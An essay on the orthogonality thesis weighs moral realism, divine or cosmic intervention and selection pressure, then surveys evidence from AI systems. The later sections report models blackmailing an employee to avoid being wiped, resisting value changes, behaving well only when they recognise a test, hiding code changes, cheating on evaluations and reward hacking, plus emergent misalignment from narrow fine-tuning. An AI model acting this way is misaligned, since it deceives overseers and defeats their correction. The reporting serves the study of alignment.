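Moral realism could matter to designers even if moral knowledge does not motivate an agent by itself. Since *U* can be anything the search can work with, designers could try to make it a score for doing what is right. The machine's moral beliefs would then affect its choices for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer's beliefs about steel affect its choices, and nobody would have to settle whether internalism is true.

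*Moral realism and AI alignment* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares versions of moral realism by what they imply about AI. On one weak version, designers can program an AI "to hold the correct moral system", whatever that turns out to be, instead of choosing a system such as utilitarianism for it. A commenter asked what this could mean, given that utilitarianism is itself a moral system. The difference is like asking a taxi driver for the best restaurant in town instead of giving an address. A passenger who might have given the wrong address can then benefit from what the driver knows, provided that they both mean the same thing by "best".

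That proviso is a serious problem for designers. They could show the machine thousands of acts that people have labelled right or wrong, much as Hibbard would use pictures to pick out what he wants it to care about. But the machine might learn to predict what people *call* right, which differs from what is right wherever people are mistaken. Those are the cases where the designers most wanted its help. More such examples would not remove the ambiguity, because the same people would label them.

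Designers might instead specify a process for discovering moral truths. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* describes a common but, in its view, oversimplified picture in which realists want to align an AI with the best available process of moral deliberation. The designers would still have the difficulty of choosing that process. To know that it reaches the moral truth, they need an independent check on its answers, and if moral facts leave no traces in the world, it is hard to see what that check could be.

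*Implications of moral realism on AI safety* makes a more modest proposal, which is to train an AI on "our best guess at what is morally correct". Its author believes that realism would make AI safety potentially far easier. The author's main worry is that an AI might deceive itself, but the author hopes that self-deception becomes too difficult not far above human intelligence. That worry makes sense only if recognizing the moral truth would change what the AI does, and an AI with some other objective can recognize the truth and still pursue that objective.

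Oesterheld recommends the realist research programme even to people who reject realism, because he thinks it would bypass the philosophical dispute and help resolve disagreements that are not philosophical. This seems at least partly right. To write the program, a realist must say what the machine would do and when it would count as having found the correct morality, and a sceptic can then argue about the program's behaviour. A PhD student objected in a comment that researchers who work on ideas they believe to be wrong tend to get stuck, because wrong ideas rarely produce results. But Oesterheld mostly wants realists, and others who understand their views well, to do this work, and realists do not think the idea is wrong.

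Bostrom considered a similar proposal, called "moral rightness", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Designers could give a superintelligence the goal of doing what is objectively right and leave it to work out what that is, since it might succeed where humans have so far failed. They would then avoid building their own moral errors into the machine. But philosophers do not agree on what "morally right" means, and if there is no objective morality, the instruction would have no clear content. Bostrom therefore also discussed a less demanding goal. The machine would choose, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity would prefer if people were wiser and better informed, and it would shut down if moral realism turned out to be false.

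In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the central task for designers is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Designers would then not need to define rightness for a machine. A realist may reply that people have sometimes agreed on terrible things, and that fairness among the people consulted does not protect anyone they leave out.

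Even a machine that did what is right might not be good for humans. Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would convert people too. Limiting it to morally permissible actions would not save them if only the best action is permissible.

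Bostrom suggests a compromise, in which the machine may convert almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but must leave a preserve, say the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. This would set aside roughly one galaxy in a hundred billion. A machine that strictly did what was right would still refuse, since one more galaxy of pleasure would be better. Designers who wanted the preserve would have to write it into the objective as an exception to morality. If Häggström's Tall Order were true, the machine would drop this exception as soon as it understood that it was wrong.

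## Whether the universe would prevent it

The build argument's fourth premise, that nothing outside the machine stops it, could be false even if the other three are true. A machine might plan brilliantly, keep its goal and ignore every moral truth it knew, and still fail because God or an older civilisation intervened, or because rivals with better goals outcompeted it.

Some religious objections to the orthogonality thesis don't involve intervention. According to Redding's *Playing God*, classical Christianity rejects the thesis because it holds that true intelligence naturally aligns with goodness. That claim is about intelligence itself and depends on the arguments about moral knowledge and motivation. Someone who expects intervention can accept that a machine could be both brilliant and wicked, but thinks something would stop it.

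### A just God and a computer's transistors

In his essay *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky remembers the God he believed in as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. That God would not fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, but would never allow horrors beyond some point. Yudkowsky asks what would happen in such a world if someone built a simulated universe and tortured the conscious beings inside it.

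Yudkowsky's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three living neighbours is alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell is dead. These rules are simple, but Life can carry out any computation, so he thinks a large enough grid could contain a conscious being.

A row of three living cells shows what an intervention would involve. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The empty cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come alive, so the row becomes a column. If this change were a step in somebody's torture, God would have to prevent it by altering the computer's transistors to keep a cell dead when the rules bring it to life. Anyone who worked out the same step on squared paper would find that the computer's result was wrong.

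God could change what the computer does, but not what mathematically follows from those rules and that starting pattern. (Yudkowsky sets aside the view that God can do the logically impossible.) In the world that follows from them, a Genghis Khan can murder a million people and die happy, since nothing in the rules prevents it. Yudkowsky thinks the real world is like this.

Mathematics also determines what the choosing program described earlier outputs. If *U* counts paperclips, stripping the town scores 900 and the harmless plan scores 100, whatever God thinks of them. To save the town, God would have to make the physical machine depart from its program or make the plan fail.

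### Where an intervener could act

An intervener could act on any of the machine's parts, and each kind of intervention would leave different evidence.

| Part | What the intervener does | What engineers would find | What the machine then wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Makes it predict that stripping the town will yield little steel | Forecasts that are accurate except where wrongdoing would pay | Paperclips |
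| Objective | Adds a large penalty for wrongdoing to *U* | A stored *U* that no longer matches the backup copy | Paperclips without wrongdoing |
| Search | Makes it skip the plan | A missed plan that the same program finds on another computer | Paperclips |
| Output | Jams the motors | A log showing the usual choice, and faults that occur only during harmful plans | Paperclips |

Only changing the objective would give the machine a better goal. The other interventions would leave a paperclip maximizer that kept failing, and it might learn from its failures. If its motors jammed whenever it tried to hurt someone, a good world model would come to predict this, and the machine would then choose a harmless plan for the same reason it would avoid a town with a strong police force.

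An intervener might instead act on the builders, for example by making them fall ill or run out of money. This would be harder to detect because projects fail for many reasons, but over enough cases harmful projects should fail more often than harmless ones.

Even a being able to rewrite a superintelligence's goals might choose not to. Bostrom gives the example of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. If a superintelligence were a person in the morally relevant sense, a just God might have the same reason not to rewrite its goals.

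### Atrocities and the threshold reply

If something in the universe prevented great wrongs, there should be signs of it by now. Yudkowsky describes reading William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany, in which Shirer recalls how hard he and others found it to believe the full extent of the crimes. Yudkowsky was horrified but had no trouble believing it, because he already thought nothing in the universe prevented such things.

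The laws of nature do not make a mechanism fail because its purpose or effect is bad, as existing harmful machines show, though none of them is a superintelligence. A land mine explodes under a child as reliably as under a soldier, and a missile's guidance computer can calculate a path to a block of flats as accurately as to a tank. In 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers in British hospitals and in businesses around the world.

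A believer can answer that God intervenes only to prevent harm above some threshold. Loving parents let a toddler fall over, but they don't let a car hit her. Human extinction might be above the threshold even though the Holocaust was not.

History cannot refute this answer. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that no guardian exists, a 40% chance that a guardian prevents any event that would kill a million people, and a 10% chance that a guardian prevents only human extinction. The wars of the twentieth century rule out the second possibility. The other two keep their five-to-one ratio, so the chance of no guardian rises to 83% and the chance of a guardian who prevents only extinction rises to 17%. Past atrocities therefore make a guardian less likely overall, but they are not evidence against one who prevents only extinction.

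Humanity's survival so far is not much evidence for such a guardian either, because anyone able to ask the question will find that humanity has survived, whether or not anything protected it. Yudkowsky says that belief in a God who never acts, however bad things get, is an obvious attempt to avoid falsification. Belief in a guardian that would step in only if things got slightly worse than they ever have is a little less evasive, because it does predict something, but nobody would be alive to observe the prediction failing.

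The reasons theists give for God's restraint are also reasons to doubt that God would stop a dangerous machine. If God allows wars because free choice is valuable, the same reason applies to letting people build such a machine. And if there is an afterlife, even extinction might not be bad enough for God to intervene. Yudkowsky's example of a horror that God could not tolerate is the annihilation of a mind, but a machine that killed everyone would not annihilate any minds if people's souls survived.

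Human free choice does not explain suffering that no human caused. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what freedom could justify deer burning alive in forest fires millions of years ago. As he understands them, C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart blame demons, who were also free to do wrong. But a God who allowed demons to cause this suffering might also allow engineers to build a paperclip maximizer.

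### Value that creates the world

A moral order might not need anyone to enforce it. The philosopher John Leslie defends *axiarchism*, the theory that value largely or entirely rules the world. In his preferred version, extreme axiarchism, the world exists because it is good that it should.

Leslie (1978), in *Efforts to Explain all Existence*, asks what could create anything if nothing existed. He argues that even then, a good universe would be possible and there would be an ethical need for one. He suggests that this need could have brought the universe into existence without a God to act on it. There would be no mechanism to investigate, and Leslie thinks that armchair reasoning cannot show whether a sufficiently strong need is enough to account for what exists.

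Leslie's theory goes much further than moral realism because it gives value the power to determine what exists. Moral realism is compatible with moral facts that never cause anything. In Lougheed (2025), *An interview with John Leslie*, Leslie recalls that Mackie called the theory "a formidable rival" to belief in a benevolent creator. Mackie found no contradiction in it but thought people should reject it along with objective values. Leslie says that intrinsic value might turn out to be fictitious.

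Leslie's theory that value decides what exists does not rule out paperclip maximizers. The theory has to allow for murders and earthquakes, which Leslie explains by arguing that one ethical need can overrule another. A world with complex life and freedom may be impossible without crimes and natural disasters. With this allowance, the theory no longer predicts that any particular horror will be absent. For example, a need for engineers to choose freely could overrule the need for the town to survive.

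Puccetti (1993), in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to*, objects that this universe could certainly be better. One axiarchist answer, in Philosophy Now's *The Best Possible World But Not For Us*, is that the best reality would contain every world whose good outweighs its bad. Ours would then be one of many such worlds and need not be the best.

That answer further weakens the hope that value will prevent an unaligned superintelligence. A world in which people live happily for ten thousand centuries before a paperclip maximizer kills them all might well contain more good than bad, and if so, it would exist. This kind of axiarchism therefore suggests that if such machines are possible, some of them succeed.

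### Deep atheism

Many people who don't believe in God or in creative value still feel that the universe wouldn't let things go so badly wrong. Yudkowsky says he once believed, without putting it into words, that human extinction was "not allowed". He finds similar beliefs in people who think technology can never do more harm than good, or that someone else would have started the Second World War if Hitler had become an architect. He suspects they held these views before they had arguments for them.

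Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". A deep atheist rejects an all-powerful, perfectly good God, as a shallow atheist does, but also refuses to assume that nature, tradition or intelligence will be good. If a perfect God made everything, some good lies behind whatever exists, even when nobody can see it. Without such a God, Carlsmith says, what is real and what is good become orthogonal, and people need evidence before expecting them to coincide.

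He illustrates this with a box of sand. If only a sandcastle counts as good, someone who shakes the box should not expect a good result. If anything except a sandcastle counts as good, a good result is very likely. Likewise, a person who mainly wants the world to be free of suffering can be optimistic about a random arrangement of matter, since most arrangements contain no suffering. Yudkowsky has more specific requirements, so he expects most arrangements to be worthless.

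A bleak expectation about the universe therefore depends partly on a view about what is good, and partly on how far evidence has already replaced the initial guess. Carlsmith insists that a clear-headed person can trust things, and that someone who found parents, institutions and nature reliable would be right to relax. He finds Yudkowsky's pessimism most convincing when it rests on facts such as disease and death, and less so when it concerns other people's competence.

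Carlsmith also sees a remnant of theism in some forms of moral realism. On these views, the good did not create nature but can still influence it through reason, so a paperclip maximizer that took up moral philosophy would learn what is good and reform. This intervention would begin in the machine's world model and then change its objective. Unlike a miracle, it would happen in every mind that reasoned well enough. Many realists expect less, and allow that a machine might know the good and not care, like the demons. The good could then change the machine's beliefs but not its objective, and the town would still need some other protection.

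### Simulators and older civilisations

Protection might also come from powerful beings that need not be divine. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be gods, ancient civilisations, superintelligences or the people running a simulation that contains the Earth. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, and if so it probably contains civilisations far more advanced than humanity.

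*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats Bostrom's paper as further evidence that people who trust in a superhuman future cannot coherently be atheists about whatever "functions as God". But the host, as Bostrom defines it, must be powerful and need not be good. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that his framework relies on poorly supported assumptions, including that aliens would want to expand and that advanced minds would come to think alike.

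Even if powerful beings such as aliens or simulators exist and have norms against stripping inhabited planets for resources, they may be unable to enforce those norms on Earth. If intelligent life is rare, Earth may be too far away for aliens to reach, and simulators may have a purpose that requires them not to interfere.

Bostrom suggests that a host could still influence a place it cannot reach. It might predict how a distant machine would behave and, only if the machine would behave well, do something the machine wants in the host's own region. A paperclip maximizer that cares about paperclips everywhere could have a reason to spare the town if it expected the host to make paperclips in return. The machine would never receive a message or see those paperclips, so it would have to infer the arrangement by reasoning about the host.

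The threat of punishment works similarly. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make another 10,000 paperclips after its current plan, unless someone switches it off. It assigns probability *p* to there being a host that would let it finish stripping the town and then shut it down.

```
harmless plan:    100 + 10,000            = 10,100
strip the town:   900 + (1 − p) × 10,000  = 10,900 − 10,000p
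```

The harmless plan scores higher when *p* is above 0.08. The machine could therefore behave well even if it thought there was almost certainly no host, because it has so much to lose. But *U* still counts only paperclips, so the machine would strip the town if it became convinced that nobody was watching, or if it had little left to lose.

Bostrom draws much the same distinction in an appendix. He expects superintelligences to recognise any reasons there are for respecting the host's norms, and to comply if those reasons are prudential, meaning that compliance serves their own interests. If the reasons are moral, he says, compliance may depend on whether the superintelligence has moral motives.

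Some goals also make a machine harder to deter. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. A machine that valued every paperclip equally would be indifferent between the two options if each galaxy yielded the same number of paperclips. It would accept risks that most people would find absurd, so the host would need a more credible threat.

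The host might not even want to protect humans. Bostrom raises the possibility that when civilisations fail to align their AIs, nearly all the resulting machines have the same goal. Nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule this out. If that goal were making paperclips, and such machines now made up most of the host, they might welcome a new paperclip maximizer rather than stop it.

Simulators who could edit everything in their simulation might go beyond threats and replace *U* whenever a dangerous machine appeared. The machine's goal would then change, but only because someone more powerful had chosen a new one, which is what the orthogonality thesis says a designer can do. The simulators also could not protect their own world this way unless someone was simulating them too. If the series of simulations ends, the outermost world has no simulators to intervene.

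Humans could also build the guardian themselves. Yudkowsky, who sees no protection in the laws of physics, hopes people might one day arrange matter so that it contains safeguards against catastrophe. A humane superintelligence that came first could stop anybody from building a paperclip maximizer later. That possibility would be a good reason to expect fewer such machines, but people would first have to work out how to give a superintelligence the right goal.

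### Land and the selection argument

Competition could remove paperclip maximizers without anyone intending it. The British philosopher Nick Land argues that the drives people usually call instrumental, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, are the only final goals that matter. In his view, nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He ranks the drive to become more intelligent above all the others, and he expects an AI that pursues it to defeat any AI tied to some other goal.

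Land rewrites the story of Gandhi and the murder pill so that the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing the pill ranks a fixed value above thinking, and that nobody can argue for that ranking without already relying on thought.

A paperclip machine can face this choice without any such crisis. Suppose it would make 10,000 paperclips as it is. An upgrade would let it make a million, but has a 95% chance of making it lose interest in paperclips. The expected output with the upgrade is 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 paperclips, so the machine accepts it, though it will probably lose its goal. If the chance of losing interest were 99.5%, the expected output would be 5,000 and the machine would refuse. Land is right that an agent might risk its goal to become more intelligent. But the machine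 decides by thinking about paperclips, so its refusal would not show distrust of thought. It could also avoid the risk by testing the upgrade on a copy.

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops Land's idea into a more definite argument. It disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself will remain devoted to some trivial goal it picked up in training. Its author accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that minds with very strange goals are possible, and "entirely" concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds.

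The proposed mechanism is that a paperclip maximizer has two disadvantages that a rival valuing intelligence for its own sake does not. As its understanding of physics changes, the maximizer must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The rival can adopt those changes, and pursuing its goal also improves the abilities it needs to compete.

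Even a small disadvantage could matter if it compounds. If the rival's resources grow by 10% in each period and the maximizer's by 9%, the rival will have about 2.5 times as much after 100 periods, and more than 9,000 times as much after 1,000. The author sees signs of the same process in humans. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration that suited their ancestors' surroundings. General intelligence, acting on those drives, led to results that include the Large Hadron Collider and people who ruin their lives over chess.

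However, a paperclip maximizer does not have to grow more slowly just because it wants paperclips. If resources grow by 10% in each period, a machine that waits 100 periods before making paperclips will have almost 14,000 times as much metal to use, so a good planner would not spend its metal on them at the start. The maximizer can study, expand and improve itself exactly as its rival does, and competition won't favour the rival if the two behave in the same way.

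The author anticipates this reply and answers that imitation for a while does not show that an agent's motives would survive long competition and repeated changes in its understanding. This is fair, but the argument still depends on how much effort it takes to translate a goal into a new understanding, which nobody has measured. The effort might be tiny for a machine that can store a precise physical definition of a paperclip. A rival that wants "more intelligence" has a similar problem, since it must decide what counts as intelligence. It could pursue many different kinds of mathematics or mind, and might have to revise its goal as often as the paperclip maximizer does.

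The author also finds it contradictory that an AI could be reflective enough to defeat every rival and still not notice that its goal was an accident of training. A critic replied in the comments that the AI would notice but not care, just as people know that their love for their children is a product of evolution and go on loving them.

Competition may not always favour intelligence, either. Another commenter pointed out that ants are very successful. AI programs can copy themselves quickly and easily and take useful tricks from one another, so a huge population of simple, varied programs might defeat a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but computer programs evolve much faster than ants do.

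Competition offers little comfort to moral optimists, whatever it favours. Carlsmith examined possible disadvantages of good values in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. Beren Millidge's December 2025 *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* discussed the writer Scott Alexander's fear that AIs which copy themselves rapidly will compete so hard for resources that human values disappear. According to the essay, the intelligence-seeking winners would not necessarily be kind and might be indifferent to human survival. They would be unaligned superintelligences with a different goal.

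### A single winner

Selection requires competitors, so a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal if it gained control of everything before its rivals could exploit its disadvantage, and then prevented new rivals from arising. Writers on AI call such a winner a *singleton*. The essay treats this scenario as the crux of the dispute and acknowledges that it could happen.

The author answers that a singleton would still need to be very intelligent. It would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants across enormous distances. In the comments, the author compared a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then broke up.

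The need for intelligence does not help the argument, because a paperclip maximizer can use as much intelligence as its empire requires. The comparison with empires is more relevant, but Rome could not copy its emperor's goals into every governor and general. A machine could give each of its parts the same *U* and check the copies against one another. The author thinks real neural networks are too messy for such perfect control, and may be right. But such a design only has to be possible, and a large initial lead would give the machine time to correct mistakes.

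A critic who had thought a great deal about orthogonality found it hard to see what the essay was arguing against. In this critic's view, even the strong thesis is about how hard a mind would be to design for someone who understood intelligence deeply and had no competitors. It does not include the claim that all goals are equally likely to arise from competition, which the critic considered trivially false. The essay's argument, if it works, shows which goals are likely to last where competition continues, so its title overstates its conclusion.

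### Which forms deny possibility

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the weak thesis is that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. Logic and physics don't require a universe to contain older civilisations, simulators or competitors. The first civilisation in a universe has no older one to restrain it, and a machine might have no rivals to defeat it. These obstacles could make a successful paperclip maximizer much less likely, perhaps too unlikely to worry about, but they don't make it impossible.

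God could be a different kind of obstacle. Many theists believe that God exists necessarily and is necessarily good. Leslie makes a similar claim about creative value, which he thinks must operate in every universe if it operates in any. If such a God or value were bound to stop every unaligned superintelligence, no possible universe would contain one that succeeded. The machine's program would still be free of contradiction, and there would still be a mathematical answer to what it would do if nothing interfered, but premise 4 would be false of every machine that could exist.

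Ruling out an unaligned superintelligence would take more than a God who would prevent human extinction, because such a machine need not threaten everybody. The machine in the three-plans example kills 50 people for their town's metal, and it might make paperclips only from uninhabited asteroids from then on. To stop that machine, God would have to intervene over as few as 50 deaths, or object specifically to killings by machines. Nothing intervened in the many cases where human beings massacred whole towns.

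## What existing AI systems show about capability and goals

Engineers have built many systems that pursue goals, some far better than people can. A single capable system with a bad final goal would prove that the two can go together at that level of capability. Well-behaved systems cannot prove that this combination is impossible, because a different design might still achieve it. They are evidence about what is likely, although twenty models trained on much the same text are weaker evidence than twenty independent cases.

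Good behaviour is also easy to overinterpret. A system may know which acts are wrong, behave well in a test, or have a good final goal, and none of these guarantees the others. A student who writes a good essay on honesty may still cheat in an exam, and one who doesn't cheat may be holding back only because an invigilator is watching.

### Programs with a supplied objective

Chess programs are the real systems most similar to the choosing program described earlier. For decades, programmers wrote them as a search through possible moves plus a rule for scoring positions, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion this way in 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The same learning procedure produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which have different rules and ways of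 winning.

The AI researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple says in *Dialogue* (2026) that he long took AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic and moral capabilities are separable. *Dialogue* is an exchange with Gabriel Alfour about whether minds converge on one concept of good. AlphaZero shows that superhuman strategy in a board game requires no moral understanding. But winning at Go is not a bad goal, and AlphaZero can only play such games. Müller and Cannon accept that orthogonality holds for machines this narrow.

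Reinforcement learning covers a wider range of tasks. A program tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Dung observes that something like the orthogonality thesis holds here, since developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including one that makes no sense as a goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

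Dung holds that the reward function determines such a system's final goal, in a modest sense of "goal" that only describes patterns in behaviour. This fits the boat, but a trained system can also end up pursuing something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully even though it was not pursuing the goal its designers had intended.

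Dung notes that a reward must not be too sparse. If finishing a long game takes 20 correct choices and a beginner makes each of them one time in ten, the beginner will finish by luck once in 10^20 attempts. An agent rewarded only for finishing will therefore learn nothing. Developers can also reward steps along the way, such as gathering wood or making tools, but the agent may then come to pursue those steps for their own sake. So reinforcement learning makes some goals easier to instil than others, which counts against the strong form of the thesis as far as this method goes. This doesn't support moral optimists, because the goals it makes easier to instil are things like gathering resources.

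Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world tasks. He doubts that his argument covers systems trained in other ways, because their final goals are harder to identify.

### Language models have no separate objective

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. They then train it on example conversations and reward it for giving answers that people approve of and for completing tasks. Both stages adjust the same billions of numbers, which encode the model's knowledge of chemistry, its skill at writing code and whatever makes it refuse a request. Nobody can pick out the numbers that make up the model's objective, *U*, so a designer who wanted a different objective would have to retrain the model and might change other things in the process.

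Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what models want from the choices they make. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models and asked which one each model would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of answering "A". Then they looked for utilities that would explain the answers:

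```
P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )
```

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance across answers, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. When no set of utilities fits the answers well, the model's preferences are inconsistent.

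The fit improved as the models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, as one would expect from Taylor's argument about coherence. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time.

Preferences also became more alike as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but this was not clearly a trend towards morality. More capable models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, as a moral optimist would hope, but they were also more averse to future changes in their own values. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

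Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converge because their training texts overlap. If so, the models' values converge as capability rises because capability and values both come from the same texts. An equally capable model trained on different texts might then have different values, but the researchers had no such model to compare. They did change one model's preferences by retraining it to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios it had not been trained on.

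The study measures stated preferences, and a one-letter answer about an imaginary outcome is weak evidence of a final goal. A model might answer consistently because it has learned how a particular kind of character would answer. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A little training on one subject can change a language model's behaviour on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when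 the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The change in behaviour therefore seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant.

This is about as close as anyone has come to changing *U* in a finished language model. Training on six thousand short programs is very unlikely to have erased what GPT-4o had learned about ethics, so it presumably still knew that enslaving people is wrong. Its behaviour in tests changed a great deal, but it is much less clear whether it gained a new final goal. It answered normally most of the time, and a competent machine whose goal was to enslave humanity would have had good reason not to mention it.

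Later work has looked at how the damage spreads. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in several domains. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions far more than others. They varied the training schedule but found no strong examples of a model learning the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training also helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the original model already contained much of what determines where the damage will appear.

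In these models, then, values seem to be linked to one another. A designer who wants an assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind may find it hard to get one this way. This restricts which combinations of values are easy to produce. But it doesn't link values to intelligence, and the combination that Betley and colleagues produced was a bad one.

### Teaching a model to behave well

Designers might hope to use the same effect in their favour, by training good conduct in one setting and getting it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do harm. In one of them, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed him and how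 often, in other scenarios, it sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. They then averaged the rates. (A token, in the table, is a word or a piece of one.)

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
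| A larger set of the examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The conversations in the last row used one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set and worked as well, although the model in them only gives advice and faces no temptation itself. The quality of its answers mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate went back up to 19%.

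A few million tokens of ethical advice probably did not change how well the model could plan. The experiment therefore supports orthogonality at this level of capability, since models with much the same abilities behaved very differently. It also gives an example of moral knowledge failing to prevent bad conduct. Models that chose blackmail often wrote first that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", and then did it because the stakes were high.

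Low blackmail rates in tests do not prove that a model's final goals are good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since examined Sonnet 4.5 with a tool that identifies concepts a model represents but does not write down. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, words such as "fake" and "fictional" became active while the model read the emails in the blackmail test. When researchers suppressed them, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

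The evidence conflicts on how far the effects of good training spread. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about the values they should have. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. Training on documents about aligned AIs improved behaviour close to the training material, but on realistic conversations and agent tasks it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs.

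Anthropic has also kept finding new kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces after largely fixing the old ones, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. If high capability brought good values with it, preventing misconduct should be getting easier without special effort, and these results give little sign of that. A moral optimist can reply that the models are not yet intelligent enough to correct their own values. That may be true, but it is a prediction about more intelligent systems that nobody has observed.

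### Whether cheating falls as capability rises

Cheating is useful for studying whether capability and conduct are linked, because researchers can count it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The rules forbid some kinds of hacking. AISI used a second AI to read the record of each run and flag actions that broke the rules, though this method probably misses some cases.

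The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each model tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. The institute, AISI, found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect this rate.

Other tests show much larger differences between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could pass a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11%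 for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, compared with 39% for the next best model and 75% to 78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

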